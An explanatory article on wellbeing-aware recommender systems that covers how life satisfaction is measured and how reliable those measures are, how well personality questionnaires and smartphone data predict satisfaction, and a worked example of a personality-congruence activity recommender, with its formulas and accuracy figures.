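# Wellbeing-aware recommender systems: predicting life satisfaction from behaviour and personality, and tuning recommendations to it

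## What is a wellbeing-aware recommender system?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, products or activities, for a particular user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples, and similar software runs in music services, online shops and advertising networks. Most of these systems choose what people are likely to click, watch or answer. A wellbeing-aware recommender system also estimates how satisfied the user is with life, or how a recommendation will affect them, and chooses partly on that basis.

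Unlike a search engine, a recommender system does not need the user to ask for anything. This is useful because, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out, nobody can search for a news event they have not yet heard of. But without a query, the designers have to decide for themselves what counts as a good recommendation.

### From candidates to a ranked list

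A large platform may hold billions of items, far too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a platform first removes items that break its rules, then runs a quick computation to pick promising candidates from what remains. The social network X (2026) says in the documentation published with its code that its "For You" feed draws on two pools of candidates: posts from accounts the user follows and posts from the rest of the network.

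Next, the system predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. At X a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, estimates the probability of several kinds of engagement with each post. Engagement means observable use of a system, such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares. The system then combines the predictions into a single number per item, the ranking score, and sorts the items by it. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

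score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is the weight the designers give that response. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, while post B has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.25, so A ranks first. If the designers decide a reply is worth only 5, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.225, so B ranks first even though the predictions about the user haven't changed.

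### What changes when wellbeing is an aim

A click is convenient to predict because it happens within seconds, belongs to one item, and the platform records it automatically. Life satisfaction changes slowly, depends on many things outside the app, and usually has to be measured by asking people. Designers therefore use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about.

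Wellbeing-aware recommender systems also involve two questions that are easy to confuse: who is satisfied with their life, and what would make a person more satisfied. Suppose an app's data show that people who cycle are more satisfied than people who don't. A model may be able to predict satisfaction quite well from cycling, but that doesn't mean recommending cycling would make people more satisfied. Good health, for example, might make people both more satisfied and more likely to cycle.

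There are roughly three places to put wellbeing in a recommender.

An activity recommender suggests things to do away from the screen, such as a walk or a call to a friend. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes one from researchers at the telecommunications company Telefónica. They worked with a mobile health app and matched its suggestions to each user's personality, for example by suggesting social activities to extraverts.

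A feed can instead keep its usual items and add a wellbeing term to the ranking score, which moves each post up or down according to its expected effect on the user or a proxy for that effect. Facebook did a version of this in 2017 and 2018, when it changed several of its recommenders to account for "meaningful social interactions", which Stray and colleagues call an explicit proxy for wellbeing.

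A state-adaptive system estimates the user's current state, such as stress, tiredness or low mood, and adjusts its recommendations to match. A music app might offer the same listener different songs on a calm evening and a tense one. The estimate could come from recent behaviour or a short question to the user. Longer-lasting conditions raise harder questions. Stray, Halevy and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer an eating disorder should hold back dieting videos that the user wants to see.

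These designs need different estimates. An activity recommender needs to estimate which activities suit which people over weeks or months, a feed needs to estimate how one more post of a certain kind affects the user, and a state-adaptive system needs to estimate the user's current state. A good result for one design is weak evidence for the others.

### What "wellbeing" refers to

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistics offices, divides subjective wellbeing into three components. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life, usually expressed as life satisfaction. Affect covers feelings and moods at a particular time. Eudaimonia is the sense that one is living well and that what one does has meaning. Psychologists often define subjective wellbeing more narrowly. For example, *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses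 of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) follows Ed Diener's 1984 division between the overall judgement of life and positive and negative feelings, with no separate component for eudaimonia.

A person can score high on one component of wellbeing and low on another. The parent of a newborn, for example, may be exhausted and short-tempered all week, but find the work deeply worthwhile and rate life as a whole at 7 out of 10. A recommender that improves this parent's mood for an evening does not necessarily improve their life satisfaction.

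Researchers usually measure life satisfaction with one question. In the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), it is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). "These days" could suggest mood, but according to the interviewer guidance, the question is meant to capture a judgement rather than the respondent's current emotional state. A companion item measures purpose by having people rate how worthwhile they find the things they do.

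To measure feelings, surveys ask people to rate how much of yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm or sad. Each feeling has its own scale because a person can feel both happy and worried for much of the same day. The OECD restricts these questions to surveys of at least 2,000 people. Unusual days average out in a large sample, but a recommender works on one user at a time, and a single answer is of little use to it because that user's yesterday may have been unusual.

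The OECD advises survey designers to put wellbeing questions near the start, and never straight after questions that stir strong emotions or bring social rank to mind. An app that asked about life satisfaction just after an upsetting video would go against that advice.

The Satisfaction With Life Scale (Diener and colleagues, 1985) replaces the single question with five statements. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals range from 5 to 35. *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) reproduces the items. The first is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and the last is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". The other three cover the conditions of one's life, satisfaction with it, and whether one has got the important things so far. The average score was 27 among the 4,999 Leipzig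 adults who completed the scale in *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues, 2025).

Feelings are easier to measure as they happen. In experience sampling, researchers signal people several times a day, typically by phone, and ask what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel. This avoids most memory errors but is a lot of work for both researchers and participants. The day reconstruction method takes less work. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as "eating breakfast" or "walking the dog", and rate their feelings in each. Both methods also produce a log of activities. Such a log is one kind of behavioural trace, a general term for records of what people do, including phone logs, location and app use.

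### How far to trust a single answer

Reliability is based on correlation, written r, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group of people. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Among the Leipzig adults, Hinz and colleagues found a correlation of −.41 between anxiety and life satisfaction when the study began, so more anxious people tended to be less satisfied, with plenty of exceptions. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, here about 17%. Over the next six years, changes in anxiety and changes in satisfaction correlated at −.30. This second correlation is more relevant to what would make a person more satisfied, but it doesn't show which change caused the other, or whether something else caused both.

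An answer on a survey is part signal and part noise. Reliability is the signal's share of the total variation:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If people's true satisfaction doesn't change between two occasions and the errors on each are independent, the correlation between the two sets of answers estimates this share. Krueger and Schkade asked 229 employed women in Texas the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The correlation was .59 for life satisfaction, measured with a question that had four possible answers. It was .64 for net affect, the balance of positive over negative feelings from a day reconstruction, and .96 for household income.

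Other estimates for single questions are a little higher. Lucas reports a correlation of .62 between answers given at the start and end of an hour-long interview, and estimates of about .67 and .75 from long-running national panels. The .75 comes from a method that separates real but short-lived changes in satisfaction from error, whereas simpler methods count those changes as error too.

So about a quarter to two fifths of the variation in single answers is noise. In *Stability and change in life satisfaction in Japan*, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) was 2.34 on the 0–10 scale. If the reliability is .7, the typical error in one answer is 2.34 × √0.3, or about 1.3 points. Someone who says 6 today could easily say 5 or 7 tomorrow even if nothing in their life has changed. These errors largely cancel in averages over many people, and Krueger and Schkade judge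 the measures good enough for comparing groups. But a system that personalises recommendations has to make predictions for one person, so it can't rely on averaging across people.

Life satisfaction scores are more stable over time when they combine several questions. Two studies that Krueger and Schkade list found that scores on the five-item scale correlated at .83 over two weeks and .84 over one month. In Leipzig, scores on the single items correlated at .52 to .56 over six years, and total scores correlated at .66.

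Noise also limits how accurate a prediction can appear. If people's answers have a reliability of .7, even perfect predictions of their true satisfaction would correlate with those answers at only about .84, the square root of .7.

### Is a step from 4 to 5 as large as a step from 7 to 8?

Averaging answers, or subtracting one from another, treats every step on the scale as equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. In April 2026, 1,127 people in the UK and the US answered a life-satisfaction question, then arranged sliders along a line, one for each number from 0 to 10, to show how far apart the numbers had been in their minds. The researchers turned each arrangement into an index by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring numbers by its largest possible value. The index is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when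 a single gap takes up the whole range.

The average index was 0.174 among people who passed the checks on attention and understanding. This is reliably above zero, so the steps are not exactly equal, but Kaiser and Lepinteur regard the departure as small. About 36% of respondents said they had meant the steps to be perfectly equal, and very few had an index above 0.5. However, sliders placed at random would average about 0.3, so 0.174 is not negligible. Three other methods mostly gave lower figures, between 0.12 and 0.17. The uneven gaps fall in different places for different people, so the step from 4 to 5 is not generally the bigger one. Characteristics such as age and income explain almost none of these differences.

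To see how this affects research results, Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Stretching the scale by a plausible amount could reverse the sign of about a quarter of all the estimates, but of almost none of the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Ratios, such as how many times worse unemployment is than a given loss of income, were much more sensitive to stretching. For a recommender, then, equal steps are a fair working assumption when estimating whether an activity helps, but a less reliable one when concluding that it helps twice as much as another.

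### Personality, effect sizes and tests of a model

Several wellbeing-aware designs use personality as well as behaviour, and they generally describe personality with the Big Five, a set of broad traits on which everyone falls somewhere between low and high. Extraversion is sociability and energy in company, agreeableness is warmth and cooperation, conscientiousness is orderliness and self-discipline, neuroticism is a tendency to worry and low mood, and openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas and art. People rate how well a series of short statements describes them, and their score for each trait is the average of their ratings on its statements. A single statement would measure a trait poorly because, as Lucas notes, a trait like extraversion has many sides, whereas life satisfaction is simple enough to ask about directly.

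Studies of wellbeing use different scales, so researchers often express a difference as a fraction of the standard deviation (an SD effect). In the Leipzig study, people who later dropped out averaged 25.9 on the five-item scale at the start, and those who stayed averaged 27.0. Hinz and colleagues report this gap as 0.20 SD. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. On the 0–10 question, with the Japanese standard deviation, 0.2 SD is about half a point. Such an effect is small compared with the ordinary differences between people, but half a point for every user of a large platform would be a large total gain.

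A model that predicts life satisfaction needs testing on people outside its training data, because a flexible enough model can memorise the people in it. Cross-validation catches this by splitting one dataset into parts. With 500 people, developers might make five groups of 100, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. But all 500 people were recruited the same way, probably in the same country and season, so the model can still learn patterns that hold only in that dataset.

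Separate-cohort validation is the harder test. Developers apply the finished model, without further adjustment, to a different group of people recruited at another time or place. Passing this test shows only that the model can identify who is satisfied. To learn whether its recommendations make anyone more satisfied, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns who receives them.

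## How well do personality and behaviour predict life satisfaction?

Personality questionnaires predict life satisfaction moderately well, while phone records predict it only weakly. The usual reference for personality is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Anglim and colleagues (2020), which *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits* (Mõttus, Realo and colleagues, 2024) uses as its point of comparison. When people rated both their own personality and their life satisfaction, life satisfaction correlated at .39 with emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), .32 with extraversion, .27 with conscientiousness, .20 with agreeableness and .08 with openness. Together, broad traits like these account for about 30% of the variation in life satisfaction, equivalent to a correlation of about .55.

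These figures could be too high or too low. When people rate their personality and their life satisfaction in one sitting, a good mood or a habit of answering favourably can raise both scores and inflate the correlation. Random error, from careless answers or different readings of the same question, makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

### Asking a second person

Mõttus and colleagues tried to remove both distortions by adding a second rater. They studied 20,886 Estonian speakers and 768 Russian speakers from Estonia's national biobank, plus 600 people, mostly living in Europe, who answered in English. Participants rated themselves on 198 statements about personality and life satisfaction. Someone who knew them well (in the two biobank samples, most often a partner) also rated them on the same statements.

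Suppose a woman rates her own life satisfaction and her husband rates her emotional stability. Her mood while filling in the form has no effect on his answers, so it can't inflate the correlation between the two ratings. But the husband knows only part of what she knows about herself, and he may read the statements differently, so the correlation will come out too low. To estimate how much too low, the researchers looked at how far two raters agree when they rate the same thing:

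"true" correlation = √[(r₁ × r₂) ÷ (a₁ × a₂)]

Here r₁ is the correlation between self-rated personality and the other person's rating of satisfaction, and r₂ is the correlation with the raters swapped. The agreement between the two raters is a₁ for the trait and a₂ for satisfaction. For emotional stability among the Estonian speakers, r₁ was .28, r₂ was .21, a₁ was .56 and a₂ was .48. The formula gives √(.0588 ÷ .2688), or .47, roughly double the raw correlations.

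The correction assumes the two raters make independent errors. If a couple share an overly positive view of one partner, the formula treats their agreement as accurate.

| | Anglim and colleagues, self-ratings | Mõttus and colleagues, Estonian speakers | Russian speakers | English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .39 | .47 | .36 | .32 |
| Extraversion | .32 | .43 | .50 | .45 |
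| Conscientiousness | .27 | .30 | .47 | .26 |
| Agreeableness | .20 | .04 | .02 | .10 |
| Openness | .08 | .02 | −.05 | .00 |
| All five traits together | about .55 | .79 | .74 | .64 |
| About 136 single statements | – | .88 | .90 | .84 |

The correlation for agreeableness almost disappears. The five trait scores overlap in most questionnaires, so agreeableness can correlate with life satisfaction partly because it overlaps with other traits. Mõttus and colleagues built trait scores that hardly overlap, and they think this explains part of the difference.

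For the last two rows, the researchers trained a model on two thirds of the Estonian speakers and tested it on the remaining third, then applied models trained on Estonian data to the other two samples. Single statements predicted life satisfaction better than broad traits because statements within one trait can differ a lot in how strongly they correlate with it. "Enjoy hurting others" and "Believe that I am always right" both count towards low agreeableness, but the first correlated with life satisfaction at −.32 and the second at .03. Feeling misunderstood by others often had the strongest correlation (−.69), followed by finding that nothing is exciting (−.61) and postponing decisions (−.51). A model with only these three statements reached .81.

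No app could achieve these corrected figures, because they assume error-free questionnaires. In the raw Estonian data, self-rated personality predicted self-rated satisfaction with a correlation of .64 using the five traits and .75 using the 136 statements. When one person rated the participant's personality and another rated the participant's satisfaction, the correlation was only about .46. An app that asks users to describe themselves could expect a correlation of roughly .64 or .75, part of which may come from mood and answering style affecting both sets of ratings. It might do worse, since Mõttus and colleagues cite a large study with a standard Big Five questionnaire that reached only .48.

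Even with a correlation of .90 between predicted and actual satisfaction, many individual predictions would be wrong. Mõttus and colleagues imagined sorting people into three equal groups by predicted satisfaction and again by actual satisfaction. About a quarter of people would land in different groups. Nearly two in five of those predicted to have medium satisfaction would actually have high or low satisfaction. The typical gap between predicted and actual satisfaction would be about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers compare to the effect of a major life event.

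### Stability over ten years

For 514 of the Estonian speakers, Mõttus and colleagues also had ratings from about ten years earlier. After the same correction for error, life satisfaction at the two times correlated at .70. The Big Five traits were somewhat more stable, at .73 to .82. Emotional stability in the earlier ratings correlated at .59 with life satisfaction at that time and only slightly less, at .53, with life satisfaction a decade later.

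A correlation of .70 means that about half of the variation in satisfaction carries over from one decade to the next (.70² = .49), which leaves room for change. The correlation would still have been .70 if everyone in Estonia had become one point more satisfied, because it depends only on where people stand relative to each other. High stability therefore doesn't prove that an intervention can't help.

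The strong link with personality also does not show that traits cause satisfaction. Mõttus and colleagues point out that traits influence a person's work, relationships and habits, which can in turn change both the traits and the satisfaction. Correlations cannot separate these influences after they have acted on each other for years.

### Do the personality questions already measure happiness?

Some personality questionnaires ask whether people feel cheerful, hopeful or depressed, and using such answers to predict life satisfaction is close to circular. To guard against this, Mõttus and colleagues dropped a statement about feeling very hopeless because it overlapped too much with their satisfaction items, along with 51 statements that largely repeated other personality statements. They also repeated the analysis with satisfaction in eight areas of life, including work, money, health and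 relationships. The combined score for these areas had almost the same personality correlates as overall life satisfaction, even though feeling misunderstood, for example, has little obvious overlap with being satisfied with one's home or country.

Replication Index's *Nuisances in personality and wellbeing research*, a critique based on the English-language data, disputes the size of the result. In its reanalysis, two narrow traits, depressiveness and cheerfulness, explained about 80% of the variation in life satisfaction after correction for error. The statement about feeling misunderstood explained only about 2% more. Most of the apparently broad link with personality reflected how people usually feel.

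The critique also found that self-ratings alone, without correction for differences between raters, gave 67%, about double the usual figure. So the second rater can't be the main reason for the high result. Replication Index suggests that the wording and placement of the satisfaction questions may have inflated it. Instead of a standard scale, Mõttus and colleagues used three statements mixed in with the personality items: "Am happy with my life", "Feel that my life lacks direction" and "Have a dark outlook on the future". People may have answered them as descriptions of their character. The two raters in the English sample also agreed about life satisfaction far more than is usual (.74 after correction, against .3 to .4), which suggests that some pairs didn't answer independently. Replication Index concludes that personality explains about half of the variation in life satisfaction.

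Mõttus and colleagues have a partial answer. In extra data from Estonian speakers, their three statements correlated at .95 with the standard five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale, after correction for measurement error. The correlation was lower, at .80, in the English-language sample, which is the one the critique examined. When they kept only "Am happy with my life", the most direct of the three statements, the best predictions still correlated with it at .82, accounting for about two thirds of the variation. But that statement also sat among the personality items, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of placement. A study that asks about life satisfaction first, in a separate block, would be a stronger test. Until then, it is reasonable to estimate that personality accounts for half to three quarters of the variation in life satisfaction after correction for measurement error, with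 the lower end safer.

For a recommender, which traits predict life satisfaction may matter more than exactly how strongly personality predicts it. If most of the predictive power comes from cheerfulness and depressiveness, a personality profile mainly measures how the user tends to feel, and is much less useful for identifying which activities would help.

### Predictions from phone data

Phones already record a great deal about their owners, which could spare people from filling in long questionnaires. *Everyday Smartphone Behaviors Predict Life Outcomes* compared how well phone data and the Big Five personality traits predict 42 outcomes, some from people's private lives and others from their relationships and place in society. The researchers studied 752 people, chosen to match the German population on key characteristics. They built a separate set of models from each source using random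 forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

Phone data predicted 10% of the outcomes better than personality did, and another 50% about as well. They worked best for outcomes that leave visible traces, such as compulsive phone use, substance abuse and socioeconomic status. Personality predicted wellbeing better than phone data did. The highest typical correlation the phone models reached on any outcome was .34, so that figure is not an estimate of their accuracy for life satisfaction.

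*Satisfaction with Life Manifests in Physical Activity Patterns Captured with Smartphones* pooled four separately collected samples, 2,272 people in all, and used their phone records to calculate 1,232 measures of everyday activity and inactivity by day and night. In cross-validation on the pooled data, the median correlation between predicted and reported life satisfaction was .18, which is about 3% of the variation. The middle half of the results ran from .14 to .21. The most useful measures captured how extreme and how variable a person's activity was, but how well they predicted life satisfaction depended on the person's personality. Two people with equally irregular weeks might therefore need different predictions, which is an argument for combining phone data with a personality questionnaire.

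Three per cent is a small share, but it comes from movement alone. *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity* added questions about distress and digital habits, and tested six types of model on about 296 adults left out of the training. The models explained 7% to 13% of the variation in life satisfaction, and 13% to 15% for happiness. Linear regression predicted life satisfaction better than more flexible methods such as random forests. This may be because there were too few useful predictors to form a complicated pattern.

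### How much do large surveys add?

National surveys cover health, income, work, marriage and much else that a phone can reveal only indirectly. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US to test how well this information predicts wellbeing. It compared ordinary linear regression with machine learning methods, including random forests and gradient boosting. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The study tested every model on people outside its training data.

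Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues began with the variables that wellbeing studies normally use, such as age, sex, health, income, employment and marital status. Linear regression explained 10% to 13% of the variation in people's answers, and gradient boosting explained 13% to 14%. They then added nearly everything else in the surveys except direct questions about wellbeing and mental health. This gave 67 variables in the US survey and around 450 in each of the German and UK surveys, according to the 2023 working-paper version of the study. With these variables, gradient boosting explained 32% of the variation in Germany, 28% in the US and 24% in the UK.

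The extra information roughly doubled the accuracy, while the better algorithm added at most 3.4 percentage points, which is still useful. In Germany, with the usual variables, switching from regression to gradient boosting raised accuracy by about as much as removing the respondent's health from the regression lowered it. The most informative variables were familiar: health and close relationships in every country, worrying in the UK and Germany, and household income in the US.

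Oparina and colleagues put the practical limit for such surveys at about 30% of the variance in life satisfaction. They compare this with the .59 correlation that Krueger and Schkade found between answers given two weeks apart, and conclude that the models explain about half of the variance that could be predicted. That share depends on the assumed reliability of the answers, and at .7 it would be about 43%.

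Student data give a similar figure. In *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures using machine learning*, a model with 37 predictors explained 33.6% of the variation in life satisfaction across eight cultures. The five best predictors alone explained 31.2%.

The 30% limit applies to a certain kind of survey data, so it doesn't contradict Mõttus and colleagues, whose five traits explained 41% from self-ratings alone. The surveys were not built to measure personality in detail, and the US one doesn't measure it at all. Oparina and colleagues also excluded the questions closest to life satisfaction, whereas Mõttus and colleagues kept many statements about feelings. A system that asks more searching questions could exceed the limit, although some of the gain would come from asking people nearly the same thing twice.

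### From a correlation to a guess about one person

Suppose a system has to guess whether a user's life satisfaction is above or below the median, the level that splits the population in half. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. If predicted and actual satisfaction both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and correlate at r, the system will be right this often:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

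The formula can be derived by plotting each person as a dot, with predicted satisfaction on the horizontal axis and the part of actual satisfaction that the prediction misses on the vertical axis, both in standard deviations. The dots are equally dense in every direction from the centre. One line through the centre separates people with predictions above the median from those with predictions below it, and a second does the same for actual satisfaction. The system is wrong about people who are above the median on one measure and below it on the other. They fall in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r), so they make up arccos(r) ÷ π of all people, and the system is right about the rest.

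For the phone-activity study, r is .18. The arcsine of .18 is 0.181 radians, and dividing by π gives 0.058. Adding the 0.5 expected by chance gives an accuracy of about 56%, so the system would place about six more users per 100 correctly than random guessing would.

| Information used | r | Share of variation | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity recorded by phone | .18 | 3% | 56% |
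| Phone data, best result across the 42 German outcomes | .34 | 12% | 61% |
| Distress, digital habits and physical activity | .36 | 13% | 62% |
| Big Five self-ratings, Anglim and colleagues | .55 | 30% | 69% |
| Nearly all variables in the German survey, Oparina and colleagues | .56 | 32% | 69% |
| 136 personality statements, Mõttus and colleagues | .75 | 56% | 77% |

Where a study gives only the share of variation explained, r is its square root. The percentages are approximate because real answers are not normally distributed. On a scale from 0 to 10, many people choose the same few numbers, and a large group may score exactly at the median.

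The congruence model in the next section has an accuracy of 70%. If that refers to sorting people into those above and below the median for life satisfaction, the model's predictions would need to correlate at about .59 with people's answers. Those answers are noisy. If their reliability were .59, even predictions based on everyone's true satisfaction would match the answers for only 78% of people.

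Most errors involve people near the median, where those just above it are hardly more satisfied than those just below. Users with very low satisfaction are rare, so a system that uses a weak predictor to find only them will miss many of them and flag many people who are doing fine.

### From phone to personality to satisfaction

Since personality predicts satisfaction fairly well, a system might spare users the questionnaire by inferring their personality from phone use and then estimating their satisfaction from the inferred traits. In the best-known test of the first step, *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) recorded 30 days of phone use by each of 624 volunteers, about 25 million events in total. They reduced these to 1,821 measures of behaviour and used them to predict scores on a 300-item personality test.

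The study's often-quoted median correlation of .37 is for extraversion, the trait the models predicted best, followed by conscientiousness (.31) and openness (.29). The models failed to predict agreeableness (.05) or emotional stability as a whole, although they predicted two narrower parts of emotional stability, carefreeness and self-consciousness.

Many of the links between personality and phone use are intuitive. Extraverts made more calls, especially at night. Conscientious people started and ended their phone use earlier in the day, and people who love order tended to unplug their phones with more than 60% charge. Worry and low mood are linked to fewer such behaviours, at least in logs that omit the content of messages.

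The errors compound when a system chains two predictions together. If the phone's estimate of a trait is related to satisfaction only through that trait, the two correlations multiply:

r(phone, satisfaction) = r(phone, trait) × r(trait, satisfaction)

For extraversion, multiplying the correlation between phone data and the trait (.37) by the trait's correlation with life satisfaction (.32, the self-rating figure from Anglim and colleagues) gives about .12. Phone data explain 14% of the variation in extraversion, and extraversion explains 10% of the variation in satisfaction, so phone data explain only about 1.4% of the variation in satisfaction through extraversion. Using this link to guess whether someone's satisfaction is above or below the median would give the right answer 54% of the time.

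Combining several traits improves the prediction a little. Conscientiousness contributes .31 × .27, or about .08, and openness and agreeableness contribute almost nothing. If the traits don't overlap, the combined correlation is the square root of the sum of the squares, about .15. This total leaves out emotional stability, the best predictor of satisfaction in the meta-analysis. If phone data predicted it as well as they predict extraversion, the total would rise to about .21. Cheerfulness, one of the two narrow traits that Replication Index found most important, was among the traits that the phone models of Stachl and colleagues failed to predict.

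The estimate of .15 is close to the .18 that researchers got by predicting satisfaction directly from phone activity, although the samples and measures differ, so the similarity may be partly chance. With enough training data, direct prediction should usually do at least as well as the indirect approach, because it can use any connection between behaviour and satisfaction, including those unrelated to the Big Five. The indirect approach makes more sense for a developer who has personality scores for many users but hasn't asked them how satisfied they are.

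Newer systems may predict personality from phone data more accurately. Stachl and colleagues recruited their volunteers, whose average age was 24, between 2014 and 2018. They expected better predictions from larger and more varied samples, more sensors, and the content of messages and photos. But even a perfect measure of extraversion would correlate with life satisfaction at only .32.

### The same person on different days

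All these correlations come from comparing different people. An activity recommender has more use for comparisons of the same person over time, such as whether they feel better about life on days when they walk more. *The temporal dynamics of the association between daily physical activity and life satisfaction* followed more than 1,300 adults for a year as they wore fitness trackers and answered daily questions about their life satisfaction.

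People reported higher satisfaction on days when they walked more, and the link was stronger among those who saw themselves as someone who exercises. Following the same people from day to day rules out some explanations that the earlier comparisons could not. For example, a cheerful temperament can't explain why someone is more satisfied on Tuesday than on Wednesday, because it is the same on both days.

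The link between walking and satisfaction has other possible explanations. Both peaked at weekends and in summer, when people have more free time and better weather. A cold could keep someone indoors and spoil their day, and a person who wakes up in a good mood may be more likely to go out.

The higher satisfaction didn't carry over to the next day. A walk may improve how people see their lives only briefly, in which case a recommender would have to keep prompting walks to maintain the benefit. Or people who rate their lives every day may be partly rating their mood.

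## How does a model turn personality and daily activities into recommendations?

Telefónica's activity recommender is an early design, published in enough detail to follow from questionnaire to suggestion. *Aligning Daily Activities with Personality* (Khwaja, Ferrer and colleagues, 2019) addresses the cold-start problem, the lack of past data that most new recommenders face. A film service can learn a user's taste from past ratings, but no large dataset paired people's daily activities with how satisfied they were. Khwaja and colleagues used personality to fill the gap, on the theory that people are more satisfied when their way of life suits their personality.

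Congruence here means how well a user's activities fit their personality. An extravert has high congruence if they spend most of the week with friends, and low congruence if they spend it reading alone. The model measures congruence by comparing two personality profiles for each user, one calculated from a questionnaire and the other from the user's activities.

### The people and the prompts

The first dataset covers 151 people in the UK, Spain, Colombia, Peru and Chile, who took part for pay between February and August 2018. When they joined, they filled in a Big Five questionnaire that gives each trait a score from 10 to 50. They also answered one question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays", on a scale from 1 to 10. Over the next two to three weeks, a phone app asked them at five random times a day what they were doing.

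Someone who answers every prompt provides 70 to 105 reports, which give only a rough picture of how they spend their time. With 90 reports, an activity that really takes up 10% of a person's time will usually make up between 4% and 16% of the reports.

In *Two edges of the screen*, Buda, Khwaja and colleagues (2023) used a very similar set-up and sent all five prompts between 8 am and 8 pm. If the 2018 study kept the same hours, its records miss most of the evening, when many people watch television or see friends.

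Participants rated their satisfaction before the app recorded any activities, so the recorded activities can't have caused the ratings. But those activities probably resemble what participants did in the weeks before.

### From activities to a second personality profile

Khwaja and colleagues sorted the reports into 15 categories of activity and turned the counts into shares:

activity share = reports of that activity ÷ all reports

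A woman who was socialising at 15 of 100 prompts has a share of 0.15 for socialising, and her shares for all 15 activities add up to 1.

The model then needs to know what each activity suggests about personality. For this it borrows a table of correlations, called C, from the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who published them in *Personality, Demographics, and Self-Reported Behavioral Acts* (2009). Goldberg had followed about 800 people for ten years and grouped their activities into 33 categories, from which Khwaja and colleagues took the 15 that best fitted their data. For each trait, the model multiplies every activity share by that activity's correlation with the trait and adds up the results:

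C·activities = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₁₅a₁₅

Here is the sum for one woman's extraversion, with invented correlations and ten of the categories merged into one row:

| Activity | Share of reports | Correlation with extraversion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Exercise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Social media | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Watching TV | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.010 |
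| Reading | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.005 |
| Everything else | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.050 |

The total moves her up or down from the group's median. The result is her exhibited personality, meaning the personality that her activities suggest:

exhibited = median × (1 + C·activities)

If the median for extraversion is 30, her exhibited extraversion is 30 × 1.05, or 31.5.

Finally, the model calculates the gap between the score she reported and the score she exhibited, as a fraction of the reported score:

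delta = (reported − exhibited) ÷ reported

If she rated herself as quite extraverted, with a score of 40, her delta would be (40 − 31.5) ÷ 40, or about 0.21. Someone with the same activities who reported a score of 20 would have a delta of about −0.58. The next table also shows the effect of doubling C·activities to 0.10. To double it, the woman would have to move about 14 of every 100 reports from television to socialising, which would nearly double her social time.

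| Reported extraversion | C·activities | Exhibited extraversion | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 | 31.5 | 0.213 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 33.0 | 0.175 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 31.5 | −0.575 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 33.0 | −0.650 |

The same calculation for the other four traits gives each person five deltas. Khwaja and colleagues used these as inputs to a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm, to separate people with high and low life satisfaction, split at the median. The algorithm treats each person's five deltas as the coordinates of a point and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

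### How accurate is the model?

Khwaja and colleagues tested the congruence model with leave-one-out cross-validation. They trained it on 150 people, predicted the class of the person left out, and repeated this for all 151. They compared it with three other models that received the same raw information without the congruence formula.

| Information given to the model | Number of inputs | Accuracy | 95% interval | Kappa | AUC |
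|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported personality | 5 | 57% | 49–65% | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Activity shares | 15 | 52% | 44–60% | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Both | 20 | 61% | 53–69% | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Congruence (five deltas) | 5 | 70% | 63–77% | 0.38 | 0.71 |

Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a model achieves, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen satisfied person above a randomly chosen less satisfied one, and guessing would score 0.5. The congruence model did best on all three measures.

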